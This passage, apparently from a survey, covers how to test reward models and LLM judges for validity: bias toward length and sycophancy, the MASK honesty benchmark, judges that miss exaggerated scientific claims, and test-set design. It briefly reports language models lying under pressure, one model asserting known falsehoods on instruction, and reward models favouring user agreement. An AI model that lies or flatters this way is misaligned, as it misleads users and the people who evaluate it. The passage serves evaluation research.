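Every method so far requires someone to list the unwanted attributes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the qualities that *should* affect a score. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to name these qualities, such as factuality or relevance, for each question and then to improve or damage an answer on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

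These edits can change other attributes too. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length again. Crome therefore includes neutral pairs, in which the same two answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the correct result is a tie. The loss for a neutral pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

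where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at .69, when the scores are equal, and rises to .81 for a difference of 1 point and 1.13 for a difference of 2. Unlike pairs that always put the unwanted feature in the worse response, neutral pairs penalize a preference in either direction.

A Bradley-Terry reward model based on Gemma 2 9B scored 79.1 on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5 with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5 with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety, where the score rose from 73.1 to 84.1, while the score on difficult conversations fell from 69.2 to 65.8. In a version of the model that compares two responses directly, Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of edit meant to preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Training without neutral pairs gave worse results than every version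 that included them.

The results on edited answers are the best evidence that Crome reduces reliance on surface attributes, because its training pairs didn't target those edits. But a reward model could satisfy the neutral pairs by giving equal scores whenever both answers are off topic, and still reward length in on-topic answers. RewardBench results can't rule this out, and Srivastava and colleagues don't report the effects of length and flattery separately. RATE could measure these two effects before and after training.

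*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers to adjust the weight of existing training pairs, not as new training examples. Before training, the researchers make small, rule-based changes to the style of the chosen responses. During training, they repeatedly check how the current reward model scores the edited versions. If an edit greatly changes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, they reduce the original pair's weight, to as little as a tenth of normal. On the hard part of RM-Bench, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When the researchers instead fixed the weights before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, probably because an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the biases the test is meant to detect.

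### Newer reward models

The reward models tested in *RATE* and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are no longer the best available. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and an older one based on DeBERTa. It used experimental designs other than the double rewrite, so its results extend the earlier ones but don't replicate them exactly.

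In one test of length, a language model expanded correct solutions to school math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The test measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length. The DeBERTa model did so more often after the expansion, but several newer models did so less often, so the effort to remove a preference for length may have created the opposite bias. However, a rewriter that adds 300 words may also add mistakes, and a single rewrite can't separate their effect from that of length.

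To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the response. They took questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly, then added an answer suggested by the user to the prompt. The table shows how often each model then scored the suggested answer highest.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
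| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A model that judged only correctness would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, which serves as a control. Even when the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa rejected it in about 40% of cases, so part of its apparent sycophancy may be general instability. The AllenAI model almost never did this, so its 58.3% in the first column is much harder to explain without deference to the user.

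The researchers also tried to remove each bias from the models' internal representations. They found a direction for each attribute by subtracting averages, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did, and removed each response's component along it. This reduced the effect of length with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses. The direction they removed seems to represent agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right.

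All of these tests start with an attribute that a person suspected of affecting the score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead had a language model propose and refine the candidate attributes. They found that Skywork-V2-8B often mistakenly favors responses with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test, and responses with hallucinated content.

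Automatically generated explanations of a reward model's scores still need checking. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why one response scored higher than another. They tested each explanation by adding the behavior it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. With the best explainer and a Skywork-V2 reward model, adding the behavior raised the score in 59% of cases and removing it lowered the score in 52%, but only 41% of explanations passed both tests.

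Requiring both results guards against some of the errors that RATE corrects. If the rewriter improves every text it edits, adding a behavior will raise the score even when the reward model ignores that behavior. But removing the behavior will raise the score too, so the explanation will fail the second test. An incorrect explanation could still pass both tests if the edit has a side effect that reverses with its direction, like the change from popular to unpopular vegetables.

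## Do judges of honesty notice overclaiming?

Most of the edits in the previous section changed attributes that shouldn't affect a score, such as length or flattery. A valid judge must also change its verdict when a relevant attribute changes. This is especially hard when judging honesty, because deleting one word can turn a careful claim into an exaggerated one. An honesty score may also measure something else, such as how confident a response sounds or how much the model knows.

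### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. Crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers they checked and 12.5% of the cautious ones. So crowdworkers marked errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, although the researchers found them about twice as often.

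The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so their rates are rough. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. This may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers marked more.

LLM judges can have a similar weakness. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether the answers were correct. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases but only 47.8% with them. The larger Llama 3 70B dropped only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges didn't show this bias. Those models are now old, but *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found the same tendency in LLMs that evaluated job interviews, which gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61.

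A judge of correctness should ignore such hedges, but a judge of honesty should consider them because they show how sure the writer is. The honesty judge should accept a hedge that the evidence calls for and penalize its removal.

### MASK: separating honesty from knowledge

If a benchmark counts true statements, a model that knows more will look more honest, even if it is just as willing to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore measured honesty against what each model believes. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Their test has three steps:

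1. They give the model a pressure prompt, a situation in which a false statement would serve some other goal, such as writing a favorable press statement.
2. They ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief.
3. An LLM judge extracts the stated fact from each response, and a program compares the results.

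A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. A separate accuracy score compares that belief with the truth, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of .87 with accuracy and −.60 with honesty. This is good discriminant evidence because the two scores come from the same examples but correlate with compute in opposite directions.

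The correlation of −.60 doesn't establish that larger models lie more. In a forum post, *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, the researchers write that they are confident honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines. One reason for caution is that the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers count in the model's favor, as do cases where the model has no consistent belief. Suppose one model has beliefs about 60% of the facts and lies on half of those. It lies in 30% of cases and scores .70. Another has beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies on 40% of those. It lies in 36% of cases and scores .64, even though it is less likely to lie when it has a belief. Larger models did have consistent beliefs more often, so this could explain some of the negative correlation.

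The top models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard now score about 96%. Scale Labs notes that evasive answers and missing beliefs made up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a high score doesn't mean that a model states its beliefs that often. Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert claims it knows to be false.

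MASK tests for definite falsehoods about checkable facts. A model can also mislead people by presenting a real finding as broader or more certain than the evidence allows. This overclaiming isn't always a lie, because the model may believe the exaggeration, but a judge of honesty should still notice it.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether LLM judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They edited claims in two ways, with harmless edits that should leave the verdict unchanged and meaning-changing edits that should change it. For a judge $J$, a claim $x$ and its edited version $Tx$, they define

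$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \ \text{for harmless edits},$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \ne J(Tx)] \ \text{for meaning-changing edits}.$$

They call $S$ invariance and $R$ sensitivity. A perfect judge has 1 for both.

A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, so it would pass any test that uses only harmless edits. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1, so it would pass any test that uses only meaning-changing edits. Neither judge needs to understand the claim. A judge that picks between two verdicts by flipping a coin has .5 for both. All three judges average .5, so the average can't distinguish them. The smaller of the two numbers is 0 for the first two judges, which shows that they fail but not which kind of mistake they make.

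Methods such as RATE, which estimate the effect of attributes that shouldn't matter, provide evidence related to $S$. In the first section's terms, $S$ is closer to discriminant evidence and $R$ to convergent evidence.

A change that helps a judge catch more faults can also make it raise more false alarms. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), LLM judges used a record to check whether documents were up to date, and missed some faults when the record had gaps. When the researchers warned Gemini and GPT-5.5 that the record was incomplete, or gave the record less authority, the judges again caught most or all of the faults they had missed, but they also raised false alarms about decoys again. The test used only 24 pairs, but anyone who counted only the caught faults would have seen an improvement and missed the false alarms.

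*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM evaluators on 1,884 edits that lowered an answer's quality and 516 that shouldn't affect its score. On average, the evaluators missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases. Sometimes they described the error correctly in their explanation but left the score unchanged. This study measured sensitivity in judges before Chen and colleagues did, although they write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had. They mainly add a comparison between two kinds of exaggeration, at cutoffs that keep invariance high.

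### One claim, two kinds of exaggeration

A scope edit makes a claim cover more situations. A strength edit makes the claim more certain or emphatic without changing which situations it covers. The table shows both edits, and a harmless one, applied to an example from the paper. Suppose the evidence comes from a single basin and is suggestive but inconclusive.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Original | The method may improve performance in this basin. |
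| Harmless edit | In this basin, the method may improve performance. |
| Scope edit | The method may improve performance in all basins. |
| Strength edit | The method improves performance in this basin. |

The scope edit keeps the "may" but extends the claim to places nobody tested. The strength edit still concerns one basin but presents a possible improvement as an established one. Neither edit requires a false number or an invented source, and the strength edit barely changes the wording.

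Chen and colleagues used four kinds of scope edit and three kinds of strength edit. The scope edits widened the population, extended the claim to a related domain, strengthened a quantifier (for example, from "some" to "all"), or turned one observation into a general fact. The strength edits removed a hedge, added an intensifier such as "substantially," or removed a condition under which the effect was observed.

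A single score for both kinds of exaggeration is convenient, but it can't show when a judge catches one kind and misses the other. *RIGOURATE* (2026), for instance, gives each claim one overstatement score, although its analysis links overstatement to several kinds of language, including words of certainty such as "will" and words of extent such as "completely."

### Who decided that the verdict should change?

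A language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that they hadn't changed any facts. Three human annotators, not the models, decided which sentence in each of the 478 pairs, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. They saw the two sentences in random order alongside the evidence, and didn't know which was the original or what kind of edit the other contained.

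On average, any two annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairs, and agreement was similar for scope and strength. The researchers kept the 246 of 288 meaning-changing edits in which most annotators saw the intended exaggeration, made up of 116 scope edits and 130 strength edits.

An earlier version of the procedure shows why human decisions mattered. It kept a meaning-changing edit only if the checking model classified the edited claim as broader. The model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time with the explanation that the wording had changed but the change did not matter. If the researchers had kept this rule, they would have removed the edits that models tend to miss, and the judges would have looked more sensitive than they were.

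The researchers dropped two of the five kinds of harmless edit because annotators agreed on only 68.9% and 40.4% of the pairs, below the 75% required in advance. Both kinds made sentences longer, the first by expanding the wording and the second by explaining something already mentioned. Part of the problem was padding such as "as is well known," which adds a claim of its own. A filter removed most of these phrases, but one annotator still thought that explaining a term changed the claim, while the other two almost never did.

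Dropping edits that people couldn't agree were harmless was reasonable, but it left only 96 harmless edits, which changed formatting, formality or word order. None tested length, one of the best-known influences on judges, so the reported invariance is probably too high.

### What the seven judges missed

The judges came from seven vendors, and none belonged to the model families that wrote or checked the edits. Each graded how well a claim fit its evidence, and Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts with a cutoff. If a judge grades a careful claim 4 and an exaggerated version 3, the two get different verdicts with a cutoff of 3.5 but the same verdict with a cutoff of 2.5, even though the judge detected a difference. To compare judges fairly, the researchers gave each one a cutoff that kept $S$ at .90 or higher.

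| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .917 | .561 | .629 | .500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | .906 | .447 | .474 | .423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .968 | .408 | .474 | .349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | .958 | .309 | .405 | .223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | .906 | .245 | .362 | .140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | .979 | .168 | .239 | .107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .979 | .093 | .095 | .092 |
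| Average | .945 | .319 | .383 | .262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of harmless edits and 31.9% of meaning-changing ones, so they did respond to meaning. But they missed about two-thirds of the exaggerations that most annotators had recognized, and even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44%.

$R$ may even overstate judges' sensitivity, because it counts a change of verdict in either direction. A judge that favors confident language might rate a claim as *better* supported after someone deletes the "may," and this would still count as sensitivity. $R$ may also understate sensitivity, because it doesn't count a lower grade that stays on the same side of the cutoff.

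The ranking of the judges is less reliable than the average. The cutoffs kept $S$ above .90, but $S$ ranged from .906 to .979, and stricter invariance usually lowers sensitivity. GLM 4.7 Flash gave at least seven different grades but used most of them very rarely, so it had only two usable cutoffs, compared with nine for Claude Haiku 4.5. If it had used more of its grades regularly, it might have had a cutoff with a slightly lower $S$ and a much higher $R$. There were also few harmless edits. An $S$ of .906 means that 9 of 96 verdicts changed. With one more change, $S$ would have been .896, and both DeepSeek and Nemotron would have needed a different cutoff.

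Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade for the same claim only 41% of the time, even on a setting meant to minimize randomness. Most of these changes in grade can't have crossed the cutoff, because the judge changed only 8.3% of its verdicts after harmless edits.

These were mostly small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may notice more. The study also covers only one construct, and Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for its four domains. A judge that misses exaggerated scientific claims may still notice an exaggerated apology or an unsafe instruction. The edits are also artificial, since each changes one aspect of one sentence. A real overclaim may be both broader and stronger than the evidence allows, which could make it easier to notice, but it may also appear in a long answer, which could make it harder to notice.

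### Why strength is harder

Judges noticed scope edits more often than strength edits, by .121 on average. The gap was positive for all seven judges, though only .003 for Llama 4 Scout. Before measuring it, Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of .33 and decided to treat anything below .10 as a refutation. When they resampled the original sentences, the gap ranged from .052 to .189. The gap is therefore probably real, but it could be below .10, and it is much smaller than they predicted.

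Differences in length don't seem to explain the gap. Scope edits changed the length by a median of 5.0% and strength edits by 5.3%, though scope edits more often lengthened the sentence and strength edits more often shortened it. The gap was .149 among edits that lengthened the sentence and .073 among those that shortened it.

The results for each kind of edit are more informative than the two averages:

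| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend to a related domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |

Removing a condition is arguably a scope edit, not a strength edit. If someone observed an effect only in dry years, deleting "in dry years" makes the claim cover wet years too, which fits the definition of scope. Moving this edit to the scope group raises the gap from .12 to about .16. Chen and colleagues also report that a different grouping, devised after they saw the results, explained 50% of the variation among the seven kinds of edit, compared with 40% for their original one. The boundary between scope and strength is therefore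 uncertain, but the judges clearly had the most trouble with hedges and intensifiers.

Chen and colleagues had expected judges to miss strength edits because deleting a hedge leaves no visible trace. That can't be the whole explanation, because judges missed the addition of "substantially", which is visible, almost as often. Judges may also treat hedges and intensifiers as matters of style. The study can't confirm this, but the checking model's comments on the 12 rejected edits are consistent with it. That model also recorded whether claims had become broader in a larger set of pairs that no human had labeled. It detected 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits.

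The paper's abstract also overclaims. It presents as a finding that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, which would explain an earlier report that prompting models for accuracy makes them overgeneralize more. But the body of the paper lists this as an untested prediction.

### Test sets that surface form can partly solve

Developers often validate a judge by checking how well it agrees with the labels in a public test set. Chen and colleagues argue that these labels are partly predictable from surface form, so a judge can agree with many of them without understanding the responses. They trained three simple predictors. One used only the length of a response, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used strings of three to five characters. The table shows how often a surface predictor identified the preferred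 response in a pair, where chance is 50%.

| Test set | Pairs | Surface accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes on chatbot answers) | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |

The abstract gives a range of 55% to 67% for five test sets, but that range covers only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses instead of choices between two responses. Surface form predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

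In RewardBench, a precaution against one shortcut created another. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers limited the length of the better responses to stop judges from succeeding by always choosing the longer one. In the released pairs, the better response is longer only 40.3% of the time, so always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did best because its designers wrote each response in three styles and compared responses across styles.

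Labels are most easily predicted from surface wording when they depend on how someone produced the responses. If a developer asks a model for a careful version and an exaggerated version, then labels them "good" and "bad," any wording habit that differs between the two versions will predict the label. Some of the same researchers had built a dataset labeled this way, and a predictor using only surface features was right on 99.6% of its pairs.

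A judge that agreed with 70% of the MT-Bench votes would do only 2.6 points better than a predictor that can't understand the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting a test set's "validation power," which is how often people agree with the labels minus how often the best surface predictor does. If people agreed with 80% of the votes, the validation power would be 12.6 points (the researchers use a version corrected for chance). When validation power is close to zero, agreement with the labels is almost no evidence of whether a judge understands the answers.

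The surface figures also have limits. Strings of five characters can capture words such as "sorry," which can be a legitimate clue when the better response is a refusal. People may also prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. The predictors also learned from each test set's own labels, which an LLM judge usually hasn't done. The researchers could train a predictor on one test set and test it on another for only two combinations of test sets, and its agreement beyond chance was .16 and .11, where 1 is perfect. Much of what the predictors learned was therefore specific to one test set.

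Surface form also can't explain very high agreement. Several reward models in earlier sections scored about 90 on RewardBench, far above 62.4. They must be using other information, but it needn't include how strongly a response states its claims. The two responses in a pair usually differ in several ways, so a judge can choose correctly because one answer is more complete or gets a fact right. Testing whether a judge notices a missing "may" requires pairs that differ only in that word, and none of the five test sets identifies such pairs.

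## Designing a test for one reward model

A reward model gives each response one score, so it fills only one row of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Because it has no separate scores for agreeableness or fluency, a researcher can't apply the construct-over-method criterion to it or check for a stable pattern among constructs. The two remaining criteria are that the reward should correlate with other measures of helpfulness, and that it should correlate more strongly with these than with measures of rival qualities. Both criteria depend on those other measures, so much of the work in testing one reward model goes into them.

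Suppose developers present a reward model's score as a measure of helpfulness, and a researcher wants to know whether it partly follows sycophancy, fluency or agreeableness. The researcher needs a set of ordinary responses to see how the reward correlates with measures of those traits. They also need responses written so that helpfulness and agreement vary independently, to see how much each affects the reward.

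### Constructs and predictions

The researcher first defines each construct and predicts how strongly it will correlate with helpfulness. The ranges in this table are invented, but in practice they would come from theory and a pilot study.

| Construct | Definition | Predicted correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How far the response advances the user's task | |
| Fluency | How well written the sentences are | .1 to .4 |
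| Agreeableness | How far the response goes along with the user's views, right or wrong | 0 to .4 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, flattery or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant | −.4 to 0 |

Most pairs of constructs should have a nonzero correlation. Clumsy sentences make advice harder to use, and users are often right, so a helpful response will often agree with them. Sycophancy and agreeableness should overlap too, since Rehani and colleagues found that people who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more agreeable.

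The predictions provide a benchmark for the reward model. If the reward $R$ depends on helpfulness $H$ and on nothing else related to agreeableness $A$, then, with measurement error removed,

$$r_{RA} \approx r_{RH} \times r_{HA}.$$

If the reward correlates .70 with helpfulness, and helpfulness correlates .30 with agreeableness, the reward should correlate about .21 with agreeableness, provided the two are related only through helpfulness. If the actual correlation is .50, the reward also depends on agreeableness or on something that accompanies it.

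### Methods that make different mistakes

Agreement between two measures is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Four methods complement one another well:

| Method | Constructs | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained human raters | All four | Halo; belief in convincing falsehoods |
| Task success | Helpfulness | Differences in users' skill |
| LLM judge from another model family | All four | Preference for long or predictable text |
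| Rule-based counts | The three rivals | Words whose meaning depends on context |

To measure task success, the researcher gives the response to someone who has to complete the task, such as correcting a budget, and checks the result. Flattery in the response is unlikely to change that result. This method works only for tasks with a checkable outcome, so the researcher still needs raters for the rest. Each rater should score only one quality, to limit the halo effect.

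The judge should come from a different family than both the reward model and the model that wrote the responses. Even then, LLM-based measures may share preferences that people don't have. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had language models describe their own behavior in a questionnaire, then had people and LLM judges rate their actual responses. No judge rated models from its own provider. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. This difference is only suggestive, because it was barely significant (p = .04) in a single uncorrected test. But a reward model built on a language model could similarly agree with an LLM judge because of shared preferences, and a second LLM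 judge wouldn't reveal this.

Counts also need checking. Contreras counted refusal phrases to measure how guarded the models were, but the counts correlated −.42 with human ratings of guardedness, so they were unusable. Word counts were more useful. They correlated .87 with the judges' verbosity ratings and .44 with the human ratings, which suggests that the judges relied much more on length than the human raters did.

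### Estimating reliability

For human ratings, the researcher can have several people rate each response and compare them. Reliability may be low. In Contreras's study, where nearly every rated response had at least two raters, the reliability of the averaged ratings ranged from .18 to .43. If the average of two raters has a reliability of .40, the average of 12 similar raters would have

$$\frac{6 \times .40}{1 + 5 \times .40} = .80.$$

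Better definitions and training could reduce the number of raters.

A reward model gives identical text an identical score, so estimating its reliability requires different wordings of the same response. Scoring three paraphrases of each response would show how much the score depends on phrasing. If scores for different paraphrases correlate .80, the reliability of a single score across wordings is about .80.

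### Crossing helpfulness with agreement

If the user is right, disagreeing usually makes the response worse. To vary agreement without changing how helpful the response is, the researcher can have the user express an opinion that doesn't affect the task. Suppose the café owner posts a budget with the wrong rent, asks for a check, and mentions that a green awning would look better than a red one. The researcher writes four responses. Two find the mistake and redo the budget, and two miss it. Within each pair, one response agrees about the awning and the other politely prefers red.

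The two sentences about the awning should be equally long, warm and confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward gaps they measured may partly reflect a preference for the encouraging style of the sycophantic responses they tested, rather than for agreement itself. If a language model writes the versions, the researcher should compare rewrites with rewrites, as RATE does. The researcher can then use raters and task success to check that the awning sentence doesn't change how useful the response is.

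Agreeing with a user about an awning is hardly sycophantic, so to test for sycophancy, the researcher adds prompts in which the user makes a checkable claim, true in one version and false in the other. The reward model should reward agreement only when the claim is true. To test fluency, the researcher adds a clumsily written version of each response, which makes eight versions per prompt.

The prompts should cover different kinds of pressure on the model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides a useful plan, with five subjects (facts, morality, users' beliefs about themselves, users' own work, and AI), seven ways of pressing for agreement, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness in the user. That makes 210 combinations, or 630 prompts with three for each combination. Inappropriate agreement was generally less common with more open-minded users, so a test that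 included only them could easily miss it.

### An invented result

Suppose the four versions receive these mean rewards:

| | Agrees | Disagrees | Gain from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Unhelpful | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Gain from help** | 0.9 | 1.1 | |

Helpfulness raises the reward by an average of $(0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 1.0$, and agreement raises it by an average of $(0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 0.9$. Liking the green awning therefore raises the reward almost as much as correcting the budget. Agreement adds 0.2 more in unhelpful responses than in helpful ones, which is a small difference.

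An accuracy benchmark wouldn't reveal this. The lower-scoring helpful version averages 1.2 and the higher-scoring unhelpful one averages 1.1, so if every response scored its group's mean, the reward model would choose the helpful response in every pair and have an accuracy of 100%. However, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 gives the helpful response only a 52% chance of being preferred. A language model trained on these rewards could gain nearly as much by learning to agree as by learning to help, and agreeing is much easier.

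A natural sample could hide the problem in another way. Suppose half of the responses are helpful, and that 90% of the helpful ones agree with the user but only 10% of the unhelpful ones do. The average rewards are then

$$.9 \times 2.0 + .1 \times 1.2 = 1.92 \quad\text{(helpful)},$$
$$.1 \times 1.1 + .9 \times 0.1 = 0.20 \quad\text{(unhelpful)}.$$

Helpfulness now seems to be worth 1.72, because that estimate includes most of the effect of agreement. If we ignore variation within the four groups, the reward correlates .95 with helpfulness and .94 with agreement. The .95 would look like excellent convergent evidence if we didn't also check the correlation with agreement.

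A regression could still separate the two effects, but only because 10% of the responses break the pattern. Helpfulness and agreement correlate at .80 in this sample, so each estimate has about 2.8 times the variance it would have in a balanced design.

The natural sample is still useful because it shows how often the two qualities conflict in practice, while the crossed sample shows which of them the reward model rewards when they do.

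### Latent correlations instead of a fixed cutoff

The partner measures also need discriminant evidence. If raters can't distinguish sycophancy from agreeableness, the two scores can't represent separate rival constructs. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) recommends judging whether two measures are distinct by their latent correlation, which is their correlation after correcting for measurement error.

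The researcher fits a confirmatory factor analysis with one factor per measure and several indicators for each, such as separate questions about flattery and uncritical agreement. Setting the variance of each factor to 1 makes the covariance between two factors equal to their correlation. Rönkkö and Cho then classify the result by the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval:

| Upper limit | Classification |
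|---|---|
| Below .80 | No problem |
| .80 to .90 | Marginal problem |
| .90 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

For negative correlations, Rönkkö and Cho use the absolute value of the lower limit. Suppose raters' sycophancy and agreeableness scores have a latent correlation of .84, with an interval from .77 to .91. The pair would pass a fixed cutoff of .85, but their system classifies it as a moderate problem because the data are compatible with a correlation above .90. If a larger study gave the same estimate with an interval from .81 to .87, the problem would be classified as only marginal.

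Rönkkö and Cho prefer factor analysis to HTMT partly because of simulations in which items varied greatly in quality. With 1,000 participants and a true correlation of .80, HTMT's 95% interval contained the true value in only 45% of samples, compared with 95% for factor analysis. But factor analysis can overestimate the correlation if the model wrongly assumes that each item reflects only one factor. For example, "the response took my views seriously" might reflect both helpfulness and agreeableness. In their simulations, a true correlation of .70 was estimated on average as .82 with one such overlap and .89 with two.

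They also warn against applying the classes mechanically. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 in a population and still be different constructs. Conversely, if one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below, their readings correlate at about .45, although both measure temperature.

When a correlation is too high, they recommend first checking whether the concepts overlap, then whether the statistical model is wrong, and collecting different data if neither explains it. In their example, a study that samples only blonde men and dark-haired women can't separate the effects of hair color and gender. A sample in which helpful responses nearly always agree with the user has the same problem, and the crossed responses add the missing combinations.

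The classes work less well for the reward itself, because a reward can depend heavily on two unrelated qualities without correlating very highly with either. In the balanced version of the invented example, the reward correlates .74 with helpfulness and .67 with agreement. With enough responses, the upper limit for agreement would fall below .80 and be classified as "no problem," even though agreement affects the reward 90% as much as helpfulness does. It is better to test whether the reward correlates more with agreement than its correlation with helpfulness predicts, and to measure the size of both effects in the crossed responses.

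### The extended Campbell-Fiske framework

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye and without correcting for error. Later researchers tried to estimate constructs and methods directly. In the most faithful version of their models, the score for construct $i$ by method $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \lambda_{ij}T_i + \gamma_{ij}M_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $T_i$ is the construct, $M_j$ is the method, $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ are loadings, and the rest is error. Constructs may correlate with one another, and so may methods. This model matches the logic of the matrix well but often can't be estimated. The software may find no solution, or it may return an impossible one, such as a negative variance. This happens even with simulated data that the model itself generated. Simpler versions are more stable, for example because they assume that methods are uncorrelated, but experts don't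 agree on which to use.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, avoid the problem by not estimating method factors. They give every combination of construct and method its own factor, so helpfulness as scored by raters and helpfulness as scored by the judge would be separate factors. This is an ordinary factor analysis, which rarely fails to converge. They then apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the resulting matrix of latent correlations. Each comparison has a standard error, so the researcher can test whether one correlation is larger than another.

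The framework was demonstrated on data about the motivation and achievement of 18,047 eighth-graders in five subjects. Students' confidence in math correlated .51 with their confidence in physics, .35 with their extrinsic motivation in math, and .20 with their extrinsic motivation in physics. The correlation of .51 exceeds the second by .16 (standard error .015) and the third by .31 (standard error .012), so confidence passes both tests in this example.

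Across the whole matrix, the same trait in different subjects correlated .43 on average, and different traits in the same subject correlated .39. The difference of .04 is many times its standard error because the sample is so large, but it is weak evidence that the traits are distinct within a subject. A researcher testing a reward model should therefore decide in advance how large a difference matters, rather than rely on significance alone.

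The framework also allows for methods that affect constructs unequally, while the older models assume that construct and method effects are additive. For example, an LLM judge might confuse helpfulness with agreeableness but not with fluency, and the pattern of latent correlations would show this.

The demonstration used school subjects in place of methods, so it doesn't show how well the framework works when the methods are as different as human ratings, task success and word counts. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three indicators per factor and regard having only one as a limitation. The three paraphrases could serve as indicators for the reward model, but task success may provide only one.

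### A geometric proposal

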